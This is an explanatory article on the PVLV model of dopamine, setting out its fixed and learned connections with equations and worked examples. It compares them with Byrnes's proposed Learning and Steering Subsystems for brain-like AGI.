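# Fixed and learned parts of the PVLV model of dopamine, compared with the Learning and Steering Subsystems proposed for brain-like AGI

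## Conditioning, dopamine and three meanings of "hardwired"

PVLV ("primary value, learned value", pronounced "Pavlov") is a computer model of how the brain produces the brief dopamine signals that accompany learning about rewards and punishments. Some connections in the model change strength as it learns, while others keep the strength the modellers gave them. Steven Byrnes has proposed a similar division for the whole brain and for brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that works the way a brain does and has roughly a person's breadth of competence. In his account, a large Learning Subsystem starts out useless and learns within a lifetime, and a small Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and other signals that train it. It is natural to call the part that does not learn "hardwired" in both cases, but that word causes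 much of the difficulty in comparing the two divisions.

PVLV comes from Randall O'Reilly's group at the University of Colorado Boulder. *PVLV* (O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, 2007) described the first version, and *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) described a much larger one. Steve Byrnes, a "physicist turned AGI safety researcher" (Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, 2022), set out the Steering Subsystem in a series of online posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

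### Learning that a light means juice

If a light repeatedly comes on just before a monkey gets a drop of fruit juice, the monkey learns to prepare for juice as soon as the light appears. This is called Pavlovian conditioning. The juice is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the animal without training. The light becomes a conditioned stimulus (CS), an initially neutral cue that predicts a US. In strict Pavlovian conditioning, the juice comes whatever the monkey does. If the monkey has to act to get the juice, the process is called instrumental conditioning.

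The light and the juice do not become linked simply because they occur close together in time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin showed this in experiments on rats in the late 1960s. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents a sound along with the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns nothing about the sound, even though the sound is just as close to the food as the light is. Psychologists call this blocking, and the usual explanation is that animals learn only when an outcome differs from what they expected.

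Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned that idea into a formula in 1972. Write r for the reward received and r̂ for the reward expected. The error is

δ = r − r̂

The expectation is a weighted sum over the cues present, r̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if cue i is there and 0 if it is not. After each trial the weight of every cue that was present moves by a fraction of the error:

Δwᵢ = ε δ xᵢ

Here ε is the learning rate. Take juice worth 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and a light whose weight starts at 0:

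| Trial | Juice expected | Error | Weight of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The steps shrink as the juice becomes less surprising. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error is −0.875 and the weight drops to about 0.44. The same calculation also produces blocking. Once the light's weight is close to 1, adding a sound leaves the error near 0, so the sound's weight barely changes.

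However, the rule does not represent time within a trial. It treats each trial as a single unit, with one total expectation and one total reward, so it cannot describe what happens at the light separately from what happens at the juice.

### What the dopamine cells do

Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire at a slow, steady rate, with occasional short bursts and pauses that neuroscientists call phasic dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) brings together recordings of single cells in awake monkeys. In one task, an initially untrained monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on to get juice. This makes the task partly instrumental, but the same dopamine pattern appears in purely Pavlovian tasks. Early in training, most of the cells fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon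 as it saw the light, and the burst came at the light instead of after the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below the steady rate at the moment the juice would have come. That was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the cells must have received input from some internal estimate of when juice was due.

These responses occurred in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine cells. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth, both mildly unpleasant, did not cause the same bursts.

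The Rescorla–Wagner error matches two parts of this pattern. It shrinks at the juice as the juice becomes expected, and it goes negative when expected juice doesn't arrive. But it cannot produce the burst at the light. No juice arrives at that instant, so r is 0, and a system trained by the rule would correctly learn to expect 0 there. O'Reilly and colleagues take this limitation as the starting point of their model.

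Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with the problem by changing what the learner predicts. Instead of the reward due now, it estimates V(t), the sum of all rewards still to come in the trial, with later ones counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The error then compares the estimates at successive moments:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV̂(t+1) − V̂(t)

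With γ set to 1 and training complete, V̂ is 0 before the light, because the animal cannot tell when the light will come. When the light appears, V̂ jumps to 1 and the error is +1. When the juice arrives, r is 1 but V̂ falls from 1 to 0, so the two cancel and the error is 0. If the juice does not come, V̂ still falls and the error is −1. These errors match the three findings from the monkeys. During training, the learner uses the error at each moment to correct its estimate for the moment before. In the simplest versions, value therefore moves backwards from the juice to the light over many trials. The hypothesis that dopamine cells broadcast this error, known as the dopamine reward prediction error hypothesis, has dominated the field since.

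### Two bursts at once

PVLV began from a doubt about whether a single quantity moves backwards from juice to light during training. For a period, dopamine cells burst at both. This is consistent with TD learning, since a half-trained TD learner can give an error of 0.5 at the light and 0.5 at the juice. But when γ is 1 and the errors are summed over a whole trial, every V̂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the total equals the juice delivered, at any stage of learning. If the bursts are TD errors, a bigger burst at the light must therefore mean a smaller one at the juice.

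Mollick and colleagues argue that the recordings contradict this rule. When more than about four seconds separate cue and reward, a substantial burst develops at the cue, but the burst at the reward hardly shrinks even after very long training. When reward comes only some of the time, the cue burst follows the average payoff, while the response at the time of reward adjusts to how widely the payoffs vary. They conclude that cue and reward bursts are "neither mutually exclusive nor conserved", and give each its own learning system. The learned value (LV) system produces the cue burst, and the primary value (PV) system cancels the reward burst.

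The long-delay result is weaker evidence against TD learning than it seems, because an animal that cannot time six seconds accurately will always find the exact moment of reward somewhat surprising. A TD learner with imprecise timing would also show a leftover burst at the reward. A slight dip spread over the wait would offset that burst, but the dip would be easy to miss.

Experiments that follow dopamine through training give the two-system view better support, though their results differ. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an early post that he has since marked as containing important errors, Byrnes wrote that the burst at the light grows faster than the burst at the juice declines. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) reported the reverse in mice, whose response to predicted water fell within a single session while their response to the odour that predicted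 it took weeks to build up. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found no significant fall in the reward response of mice over 800 trials, even as the cue response kept rising. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) found the textbook pattern in rats, with one response declining as the other grew. The order clearly depends on the task, and perhaps on where in the brain one measures. This variation is much easier to explain if two sites learn at their own speeds than if a single estimate controls both responses.

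A second argument for PVLV has held up less well. In 2007, O'Reilly and colleagues pointed out that there was no good evidence of a dopamine burst moving gradually backwards from reward to cue, as some TD models predict. Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues found such a shift in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020). They lengthened the delay between an odour and a drop of water and analysed each mouse separately. In every mouse, the peak of the dopamine signal moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial. They add that not every TD model requires such a shift, so its absence from the older recordings was never decisive evidence against TD learning.

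The hypothesis itself faces other challenges, including evidence that dopamine supports learning when no reward is involved. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the TD framework to be either much improved or abandoned.

### The brain areas involved

A handful of structures recur in both PVLV and Byrnes's proposal.

- The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe. Its basolateral part resembles cortex and links cues to particular USs; its central part resembles striatum and, in PVLV, weighs how likely a US has become and sets off dopamine bursts.
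- The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, sits below the cortex towards the front of the brain. In PVLV it learns when a US is due and cancels the burst that the US would otherwise cause.
- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and much else. In PVLV its lateral part carries US signals, such as the arrival of food, into the dopamine system.
- The lateral habenula is a small structure near the middle of the brain whose activity makes dopamine cells pause.
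- The midbrain dopamine cells occupy two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, and release dopamine in the striatum, the amygdala and the frontal cortex, among other places.
- D1 and D2 receptors are two kinds of protein through which other cells respond to dopamine. In PVLV, pathways rich in D1 strengthen after bursts and pathways rich in D2 after pauses, so a pair of them can hold the evidence for and against the same US.

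### What "hardwired" can mean

"Hardwired" can mean that a connection does not change in a simulation, that a circuit in an adult brain is stable and does its job without further training, or that the genome specifies what the circuit does. Biologists call the third meaning "innate". People easily shift from one meaning to another. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as "relatively static" and also as a set of rules "hand-coded" by evolution, which combines a claim about stability with a claim about the genome. The essay then concedes that these structures have some plasticity.

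Modelers can fix a connection in a model even when they believe the brain learns it. When there is a gap between the end of the light and the juice, the animal has to hold the light in working memory. O'Reilly and colleagues hold that animals must learn to do this, and another model from the same group learns it. But in the 2007 PVLV simulations, they supplied the remembered light as a ready-made input because they wanted to study something else. That code therefore isn't evidence that working memory for lights is stable in an adult monkey, let alone that a monkey is born with it.

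Inferring that a stable adult circuit is innate is more tempting, given the results in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used light to activate D1 cells in the nucleus accumbens of mice with no training on any relevant task. They used seven patterns of stimulation, including steady trains of pulses and rising and falling ramps. The D1 cells followed the patterns closely, but the dopamine cells fired a burst when stimulation began, and their firing dropped when it ended. During a long steady train, they settled slightly below their resting rate. The TD formula gives this response when D1 activity is used as V̂ and γ is below 1. If the dopamine cells had tracked only the rate of change in D1 activity, they would have settled at their resting rate.

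This is good evidence that the wiring between D1 cells and dopamine cells computes something close to a temporal difference, and that the mice did not need laboratory conditioning to acquire it. But the mice were between 2 and 12 months old at surgery, so they had already spent weeks or months finding food and water, and the circuit could have tuned itself on that experience. Its stability in adults does not show that it is innate, since learned traits such as a native accent can also be very stable. To show that the genome specifies the computation, researchers would want recordings from very young animals, or mice raised without the relevant experience, or a genetic change that alters the filter in a predictable way. Campbell and colleagues ran none of these tests, and their result does not depend on them.

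Innate circuits can also change with experience. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, belongs to the Steering Subsystem in Byrnes's division. *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli in visual classical conditioning* (2026) reports that the structure's response to a flash of light grew stronger as the flash came to predict reward, and that the stronger response drove the dopamine cells.

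## The parts of PVLV that do not learn

In the 2020 version of PVLV, every connection that learns ends in the amygdala or the ventral striatum. The inputs come from outside the network, and the stages between those two structures and the dopamine cells work the same way on every trial. Mollick and colleagues call such parts "nonlearning" to describe the simulation, without making a claim about the genome.

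A typical trial runs for five steps of 100 milliseconds. Nothing happens in the first. A cue comes on in the second and stays on, the US may or may not arrive in the fourth, and all stimuli end in the fifth.

### What the experimenter supplies

Eight units stand for USs, four for rewards and four for punishments. O'Reilly and colleagues' documentation for a later version of the software lists the rewards as water, food, a mate and "other", and the punishments as shock, nausea, something sharp and "other". The experimenter's script simulates giving food by switching on the food unit. Mollick and colleagues match the reward units to brain areas such as the lateral hypothalamus, and the punishment units to areas such as the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem structure that responds to aversive events.

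The hypothalamus therefore computes nothing in PVLV. The network has no layer for it, although diagrams of the model, including one in a student guide on pkg.go.dev, label a lateral hypothalamus among the working parts. The experimenter decides whether food is good, and whether it is worth less after a large meal, by choosing which unit to switch on and how strongly. In Byrnes's proposal, the hypothalamus and brainstem make these judgements.

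Separate reward channels let PVLV account for learning that a model with a single number for reward would not predict. Suppose a light already predicts chocolate milk, and the experimenter then adds a sound and gives vanilla milk of equal value. With a single number for reward, there is no prediction error, so the light should block learning about the sound. In some experiments, though not all, animals learn about the sound anyway. In PVLV, the light activates the cells for chocolate while vanilla arrives on its own channel. Together they raise the amygdala's output, and the resulting dopamine burst can drive learning about the sound.

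The script also supplies the cues and the context. Each of twelve cues has its own unit, and further units represent the setting in which a cue appears. The context units matter for extinction, when a cue is no longer followed by its US and the animal stops responding to it. Because no US arrives on an extinction trial, the network needs some positive input that it can associate with the absence of food. The authors connect context only to the amygdala cells that learn during extinction, because recordings found that only those cells receive input from the medial prefrontal cortex. They describe leaving out contextual input to the other cells as a deliberate oversimplification.

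The script also supplies a signal for the time since the cue, which the patch cells of the ventral striatum need to cancel a reward at the right moment. Mollick and colleagues suppose that this signal comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, where a pattern of activity would start at the cue and change steadily until the US. In the simulation, each pairing of a cue with a US has a row of five units, one per time step, and the script turns them on in order. PVLV learns only which of these units should produce an expectation. The signal itself is neither innate nor learned in the model, although Mollick and colleagues expect that a real animal acquires it along with the association.

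Two of the model's results depend on how the authors control this timing signal. If a monkey gets its juice early, the dopamine cells burst, but they do not pause when the juice would usually have come. PVLV reproduces this because the script clears the timing signal as soon as the reward arrives. The model also reproduces the large burst that remains at the reward after long delays, one of the findings the authors use to argue for two learning systems. To produce it, they weaken the timing signal by hand as the delay grows. Both simulations show that the rest of the circuit behaves correctly given a suitable timing signal, but not that the orbitofrontal cortex provides one.

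### Fixed connections into and out of the amygdala

Each US unit connects to its own cells in the basolateral and central amygdala through weights that never change, so food activates the food cells regardless of what the animal has learned. This activity serves as a teaching signal, since a cue that was on one step earlier strengthens its connections to the cells the US has just activated. If the US connections could drift, the food cells might start to respond to shock, and the learned associations between cues and food would become misleading.

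The biological reason is that the basolateral amygdala receives US signals directly from several brainstem areas, and that many amygdala cells in adult animals keep responding to the same kind of US, though this doesn't show that they do so from birth. The US units have no connection to the cells that represent evidence against a US, because those cells are trained on trials where no US arrives.

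The lateral part of the central amygdala has two units for each US, one for evidence that the US is coming and one for evidence that it is not, and they inhibit each other. The medial part subtracts the second from the first, so if the evidence for food is 0.9 and the evidence against it is 0.3, the output for food is 0.6. This arrangement is based on the central amygdala's resemblance to the striatum, where opposing pathways are well established, and on recordings that found separate cells for the presence and the absence of an aversive US.

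The model next adds the outputs for the four rewards, including food and water, into a single number. The outputs for the four punishments have no route to the dopamine cells.

That number goes to the pedunculopontine nucleus, a small area in the brainstem, which passes on only increases. If A is the summed output of the central amygdala, the nucleus sends

max(0, A(t) − A(t−1))

Suppose A is 0 before the cue, 0.6 for two steps after it, and then 0 again. The nucleus sends 0.6 when the cue appears and 0 at every other step. Without the cut-off at zero, it would send −0.6 when the amygdala's activity returned to 0.

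Mollick and colleagues give two biological reasons for this design. Sustained activity in the basolateral amygdala does not seem to keep dopamine cells bursting, so some stage has to convert the level of amygdala activity into a signal of how it changes. They also hold that only the habenula causes dopamine pauses, so a fall in amygdala activity must not lower dopamine. A third, computational reason is that amygdala activity drops when a reward ends, and a dopamine pause at that moment would undo some of the learning that the reward had just caused.

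In recordings, some cells in the pedunculopontine nucleus respond to rewards and others to cues that predict them. Some researchers suggest that this nucleus calculates the whole reward prediction error. In PVLV, it has a much smaller role, and the learning happens upstream, in the amygdala.

This cut-off is also part of why PVLV needs a second system. In temporal-difference learning, a fall in value cancels the reward. The cut-off discards that fall, so the ventral striatum has to cancel the reward instead.

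### Fixed parts that control learning elsewhere

Some fixed connections only determine whether other connections can learn. The main ones run from the basolateral amygdala to the ventral striatum. When a cue activates the food cells in the amygdala, these connections allow the food cells in the ventral striatum to learn, but not the cells for water and shock. In the later software, O'Reilly and colleagues implement this almost as an on-off switch. Learning in the receiving cells stops below a threshold of about 0.1.

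The connections gate patch cells rather than excite them, because ordinary excitatory input would make the cells fire as soon as the cue appeared instead of when the US is due. Gating lets the timing signal determine when they fire. This choice has some physiological support, since amygdala input can make dopamine terminals in the ventral striatum release dopamine even when the dopamine cells do not fire.

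The evidence that food cells connect to food cells is weaker. Mollick and colleagues describe the links as "a kind of hard-wired one-to-one connectivity" but call the evidence limited and circumstantial. Some cells in both areas respond to particular USs, and the projection between the areas is roughly topographic, meaning that neighbouring cells tend to connect to neighbouring cells. Neither fact shows that the matching is as exact as the model requires. Elsewhere they predict that the one-to-one pattern will exist "by adulthood", which leaves open whether the genome or early experience produces it. As a test, they propose silencing the amygdala's food cells, which should weaken the effect of food cues on food-seeking actions without changing the effect of water cues.

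Similar gates inside the amygdala limit what the model learns from USs that do not occur. Countless USs are absent at any moment, and an animal that learned from every absence would learn mostly nonsense. In PVLV, the cells that represent evidence against food can learn only while the cells that represent evidence for food are active, so the model learns from missing food only when it had predicted food.

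Receptor types are fixed too, and they set the direction of learning: bursts strengthen the active inputs of D1 cells and weaken those of D2 cells, and pauses do the reverse. The modellers label every learning cell as D1 or D2 and as belonging to a particular reward or punishment, and the labels determine what the cell can come to represent:

- An unexpected reward causes a burst, which trains the D1 cells for "food is coming".
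- A missing reward causes a pause, which trains the D2 cells for "food is not coming".
- A punishment causes a pause, which trains the D2 cells for "shock is coming".
- A missing punishment causes a burst, which trains the D1 cells for "shock is not coming".

Experience determines only which cues and times activate each cell.

This scheme has good support in the striatum. In the amygdala, drugs that block D2 receptors impair fear learning, and drugs that block D1 receptors impair fear extinction, as the scheme predicts. The authors still call the evidence for the full arrangement circumstantial, and their further division of ventral striatal cells into eight types (reward or punishment, D1 or D2, patch or matrix) speculative.

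### The lateral habenula

The lateral habenula brings together more signals than any other fixed part of PVLV. Its cells normally fire about 20 to 30 times a second. They fire faster when something bad happens and slower when something good happens, whether the animal is working for juice or waiting for an air puff. Because habenula cells excite their targets, they can silence dopamine cells only through an inhibitory stage. A tiny cluster of cells called the rostromedial tegmental nucleus provides most of this inhibition. PVLV merges the two structures into one unit whose activity runs from −1 to 1, where 0 represents the normal firing rate.

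| Event | Effect on the habenula | Result for dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| A punishment arrives | Excites | Pause |
| A reward arrives | Inhibits | Burst |
| An expected reward falls due | Excites | Pause, unless the reward arrives and offsets it |
| An expected punishment falls due | Inhibits, at a discount | Smaller pause, or a weak burst if the punishment does not come |
| A cue for reward appears | Inhibits | Burst |
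| A cue for punishment, or for a missing reward, appears | Excites | Pause |

Pain signals reach the real habenula from the spinal cord and related structures. The inhibition that accompanies food may come directly from the lateral hypothalamus. The other four effects begin in the ventral striatum, where patch cells produce the two expectations and matrix cells respond to the cues. These effects reach the habenula through the pallidum, which relays output from the striatum.

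The model gives each of these four a definite sign, but the anatomy is less clear. When Hong and Hikosaka stimulated many points in the striatum, habenula cells responded with excitation, inhibition or nothing at all, in a patchy pattern that could not be predicted from location. The known wiring is compatible with the signs PVLV requires but does not confirm them.

*A reward that does not come.* Leaving out an overall gain, the habenula's activity is

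H = B − G + 1.7E − dP

B is the larger of the punishment received and the response to a bad cue, and G is the larger of the reward received and the response to a good cue. E is the patch cells' expectation of reward at this moment, P is their expectation of punishment, and d is a discount factor less than 1. The 1.7 is a gain that the modellers set.

In simulation 1b, the authors used this unit to explain why the habenula stays quiet when an expected reward arrives. If the animal has learned to expect a reward of 1 and patch activity is 0.6, the expectation contributes 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 and the reward contributes −1, so H is 0.02, practically the normal rate. If the experimenter withholds the reward, nothing offsets the 1.02, so H rises to its ceiling of 1 and the dopamine cells pause. If a reward of 1 comes when the animal expects nothing, H is −1.

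These results match recordings that Matsumoto and Hikosaka made in monkeys in 2007, in which habenula activity stayed flat when a predicted reward arrived and rose when the reward did not come. Mollick and colleagues infer that the habenula cannot be what cancels the dopamine burst at an expected reward, and that a direct inhibitory connection from the patch cells probably does so. The first inference is sound, but the second needs separate anatomical evidence that patch cells contact dopamine cells, because a quiet habenula is equally compatible with any other source of inhibition. The recordings also cannot show whether the habenula was quiet because two inputs balanced, as in the model, or because neither input was active.

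In PVLV, the patch cells have two routes to the dopamine cells because their two effects need different timing. To cancel a burst completely, inhibition has to start slightly before the reward, whereas a pause for a missing reward can only start after the reward is late. Recordings support this distinction, since omission pauses begin later than bursts do. Simulation 1b doesn't test it, because both effects fall within the same 100-millisecond step.

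In PVLV, only the habenula causes dopamine pauses, partly because it becomes more active before dopamine cells pause and stimulating it makes them pause. The case also rests on anatomy, since Mollick and colleagues know of no projection from the amygdala to the habenula, citing a 1977 tracing study. A cue for shock must therefore lower dopamine by another path, and they choose the matrix cells of the ventral striatum because they know of no alternative. So the amygdala learns about shock in PVLV but has no direct part in the dopamine pause that a shock cue causes.

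The claim is strongest if it refers to the habenula and the rostromedial tegmental nucleus together. The rostromedial tegmental nucleus also receives input directly from the parabrachial nucleus, and the authors accept that this input could cause pauses without involving the habenula. Because the model merges the two structures, it does not represent these routes separately. The model also assumes that the merged unit cannot learn, which experiments on the real habenula can test.

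In 2009, Matsumoto and Hikosaka reported that dopamine cells still paused at an air puff after long training in which a cue predicted every puff. PVLV reproduces this with the discount d. If d is 0.8 and the animal fully expects a punishment of 1, then H is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a small pause remains however long training continues.

The discount also weakens relief. Suppose the punishment comes half the time and the expectation is 0.5. H is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when the punishment comes, which gives a large pause, and −0.4 when it doesn't, which gives a smaller burst. The guide on pkg.go.dev describes the same imbalance in the simulation. Weak relief bursts also appear in recordings, but it is unclear whether they are strong enough to teach an animal which actions keep it safe.

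Mollick and colleagues argue that the discount is useful. An animal should keep trying to avoid a shock even when it knows the shock is coming, but once it can count on a reward, it does better to look for a larger one. This plausibly explains why evolution might favour such a discount, but the evidence that the discount exists comes from the recordings.

A second adjustment in the habenula unit limits bursts in the opposite situation. Tobler, Dickinson and Schultz taught monkeys that a cue meant an otherwise expected reward would not come. The cue caused a dopamine pause when shown alone. If the dopamine cells simply signaled prediction errors, a burst should have followed when nothing worse happened, but the researchers looked for one and found none. PVLV therefore reduces the habenula's response whenever the evidence against a reward outweighs the evidence for it.

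### The sum in the dopamine cells

The main dopamine unit combines these signals in a fixed order. It first takes the largest of three possible causes of a burst: the reward itself, the increase passed on by the pedunculopontine nucleus, and any drop in habenula activity below its normal rate. It then subtracts the expectation signaled by the patch cells, without letting the result fall below zero. Finally, it subtracts any habenula activity above the normal rate.

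Using only the largest cause prevents double counting. An unexpected reward of 1 reaches the dopamine unit directly and also pushes the habenula down to −1. Adding the two effects would give a burst of 2. Stopping at zero keeps the direct connection from causing pauses. When an expected reward is missing, the patch cells have no burst to cancel, so the whole pause comes through the habenula.

The two routes from the patch cells also have to be equally strong. Dopamine trains the expectation, so the expectation grows until the dopamine response at the reward disappears. If both routes have a gain of 1.7, this happens when the expectation reaches 1/1.7, or about 0.59, which is why 0.6 was a realistic figure in the example above. Suppose instead that the direct route had a gain of only 1. It would leave a burst of 1 − E, while the habenula would cause a pause of 1.7E − 1. These cancel when E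 is about 0.74. Dopamine would look normal, but the habenula would be active at about 0.26 every time an expected reward arrived, contrary to the 2007 recordings. In PVLV, the modellers keep the gains equal. In a brain, evolution, development or learning would have to do this, and the model does not address which.

Mollick and colleagues leave the biological basis of the dopamine unit's calculation to future research. This is a significant gap because every signal that affects dopamine in the model passes through that calculation.

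A second dopamine unit represents a small group of cells near the midline that burst in response to punishment. Its activity mirrors that of the main unit, and no other part of the model uses its output.

### The fixed components

| Component | What it does in the model | Reason the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| US connections into the amygdala | Activate the cells for one kind of US whenever that US arrives | Direct brainstem inputs; amygdala cells that keep responding to one kind of US |
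| Central amygdala output | Subtracts the evidence against each US from the evidence for it | Resemblance to the striatum; separate cells for presence and absence |
| Pedunculopontine nucleus | Passes on increases in the summed reward output and ignores decreases | Steady amygdala activity does not sustain bursts; pauses come from the habenula |
| Amygdala links to the ventral striatum | Allow learning only in cells for the US that the cue predicts | Limited and circumstantial evidence of matching cells |
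| Gates within the amygdala | Allow learning about a missing US only when the model expected it | Mainly computational: absence has no signal of its own |
| D1 and D2 receptor types | Determine whether bursts or pauses strengthen a cell's inputs | Well supported in the striatum, less so in the amygdala |
| Lateral habenula, with the rostromedial tegmental nucleus | Weighs good and bad events against expectations and causes every pause | Recordings, stimulation and the lack of a known route from the amygdala |
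| Discount on expected punishment | Keeps part of the pause at a fully predicted punishment | Pauses at predicted air puffs after long training |
| Main dopamine unit | Takes the largest cause of a burst, then subtracts expectation and habenula activity | None yet for the calculation itself |

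## The parts of PVLV that learn

The connections that learn in the 2020 model end on four groups of cells, two in the amygdala and two in the ventral striatum. The connections from the cues start out weak and diffuse, so at first a light is no more strongly associated with juice than with shock.

| Site | Inputs that learn | What the cells come to represent | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | Cues (evidence for a US) and contexts (evidence against it) | Which US a cue predicts, and where that US fails to follow | Equations 1 and 2 |
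| Lateral central amygdala | Cues | How strong the evidence for each US is | Equations 1 and 2 |
| Ventral striatum, patch | Timing signal | How much of each US is due now | Equation 3 |
| Ventral striatum, matrix | Cues | Which US a cue announces, as soon as the cue appears | Equations 4 and 5 |

### Learning in the amygdala

In the basolateral amygdala, each US has one group of cells for evidence that it is coming and another for evidence that it is not. This is the only part of the network where a pattern across several cells stands for a US. Elsewhere a single unit does the job. The connections from the cues to the evidence-for cells change according to

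Δw = ε x(t−1) (1 + |δ|) (y* − y(t−1))  (1)

Here w is the strength of the connection, ε is the learning rate, and x(t−1) is the activity of the cue's unit one time step ago. The receiving cell's activity one step ago is y(t−1). Phasic dopamine is δ, positive for a burst and negative for a pause, and |δ| is its size regardless of sign. The remaining term, y*, is the cell's present activity once dopamine has acted on it:

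y* = g(I + γ f(δ) y)  (2)

Here, I is the cell's excitatory input, y is its activity, γ is a gain that depends on cell type, and g converts input into activity. The function f(δ) rises with dopamine in D1 cells and falls with it in D2 cells. Because y multiplies the dopamine term, dopamine has no effect on silent cells.

A connection therefore strengthens if its cue was on and the cell then became more active. Juice makes the juice cells more active through their fixed input, which strengthens the connection from a light that was on just before. Once the light alone drives those cells almost as hard as juice does, the juice adds little and learning slows, much as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Unlike the corresponding term in that rule, y* is not an amount of reward, and unlike the one in TD learning, it contains no explicit forecast of future reward. Competition between cells can also shape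 what they come to represent.

The rule uses the cue's activity from the previous step because animals generally fail to learn when a cue precedes the US by less than 50 to 100 milliseconds. Using the earlier activity also prevents a runaway loop, in which the burst at the light would strengthen the light's own connections, making the next burst bigger and strengthening them further. On the step when the light appears, x(t−1) is still 0, so the burst cannot strengthen those connections.

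The lateral central amygdala learns by the same rule. Its evidence-for cells receive the cues directly, so they can learn a simple association even without the basolateral amygdala, as animals can. Its evidence-against cells have no context input and depend on the basolateral amygdala for information about missing rewards.

### A discrepancy in the first equation

As printed, equation 1 allows the amygdala to learn without phasic dopamine. If δ is 0, the factor (1 + |δ|) is 1 and learning continues at the basic rate. Yet Mollick and colleagues write that learning requires some phasic dopamine, because otherwise the drop in activity when a US ends would undo the learning from its onset. Their appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it refers back to the same equation.

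With the printed version, a well-trained light would lose a little of its value on every rewarded trial. Suppose juice drives a juice cell to an activity of 1, the light alone drives it to a, and the animal has come to expect the juice, so δ is about 0 throughout. When the juice arrives, the cell's activity rises by 1 − a, and the connection gains ε(1 − a). When the light and juice end together, the activity falls from 1 to 0, and the connection loses ε. The net change is −εa.

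The software is consistent with the prose description. In documentation for a port of the 2020 model, O'Reilly and colleagues replace the 1 with an adjustable baseline that "should be near zero", for this reason. They also suggest treating dopamine signals smaller than about 0.02 as no signal. The factor is then roughly proportional to |δ|, and the end of the juice produces no learning because it causes no dopamine signal.

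The printed factor appears again in a 2022 rewrite by O'Reilly and colleagues, so it is probably not a misprint. But the rewrite compares a cell's activity within a single time step, before and after dopamine arrives, instead of comparing successive steps. In that version, the end of the juice need not register as a loss, and a baseline of 1 would do less harm.

### Learning in the ventral striatum

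Patch cells learn from the timing signal that the script supplies. Their rule is

Δw = ε f(δ) x max(y, b)  (3)

where x is now the activity of a timing unit, y is the patch cell's own activity, and b is the gating signal from the matching cells in the basolateral amygdala. The other symbols keep their meanings. If the rule used y alone, a silent patch cell could never start learning, because the product would always be 0. The amygdala's signal stands in until the cell's own activity exceeds it.

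The dopamine cells subtract expected from received reward, so Equation 3 doesn't include that step. Unexpected juice causes a burst in the dopamine cells, which strengthens the D1 patch cells that are active when juice is due. On later trials, those patch cells inhibit the dopamine cells at that moment. Learning stops when the juice no longer causes a burst, so PVLV reaches the same end point as the Rescorla-Wagner model.

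Matrix cells have a different problem. They respond to the light when it appears, but the dopamine signal that should train them comes with the juice, 200 milliseconds later in the simulation. The model bridges the gap with a trace, a temporary mark on each connection:

tr = x y  (4)

Δw = ε f(δ) tr  (5)

When a cue unit with activity x helps to activate a matrix cell with activity y, the connection between them acquires the trace tr. The trace stays until a later dopamine signal converts it into a lasting change in the connection, and is then cleared. Experiments on striatal cells support something like this mechanism, since dopamine can strengthen the cells' inputs if it arrives between about 50 and 2,000 milliseconds after the cells were active.

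Matrix cells act on the habenula, and they may also open a gate that lets an expected outcome into working memory in the orbitofrontal cortex. Mollick and colleagues call that idea somewhat speculative, and the simulations use the scripted timing signal instead.

### One light and one drop of juice

A stripped-down version of the model shows how these rules work together. Let A be the size of the burst at the light, which depends on the amygdala, and let P be the amount of the juice's burst that the patch cells cancel. With juice worth 1, the dopamine signal at the juice is δ = 1 − P. After each rewarded trial,

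ΔA = 0.4 δ (1 − A)

ΔP = 0.1 δ

The first line is equation 1 with a baseline of zero and without dopamine's effect on the cells' activity. The second is equation 3 with the gating and gains included in the learning rate. The rates of 0.4 and 0.1 are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Trial | Dopamine at the light | Cancelled by patch cells | Dopamine when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
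| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 42, no juice | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

On the first trial the light has no effect on dopamine. The juice then activates the juice cells in the amygdala and causes a full burst. Because the light was on one step earlier, its connections to those cells strengthen, and A rises to 0.4. The patch cells learn more slowly from the same burst, and P reaches 0.1.

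By the fourth trial there are two large dopamine bursts, one at the light and one at the juice. They add up to 1.47, and a TD learner with no discounting could not produce that total from juice worth 1. In PVLV, the amygdala builds the burst at the light while the patch cells remove the burst at the juice, so nothing moves from the juice to the light.

After forty trials, the light causes almost the whole burst and the juice causes almost none. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the dopamine cells pause. The pause weakens the patch cells' expectation from 0.99 to 0.89 and starts to train the cells that gather evidence against juice.

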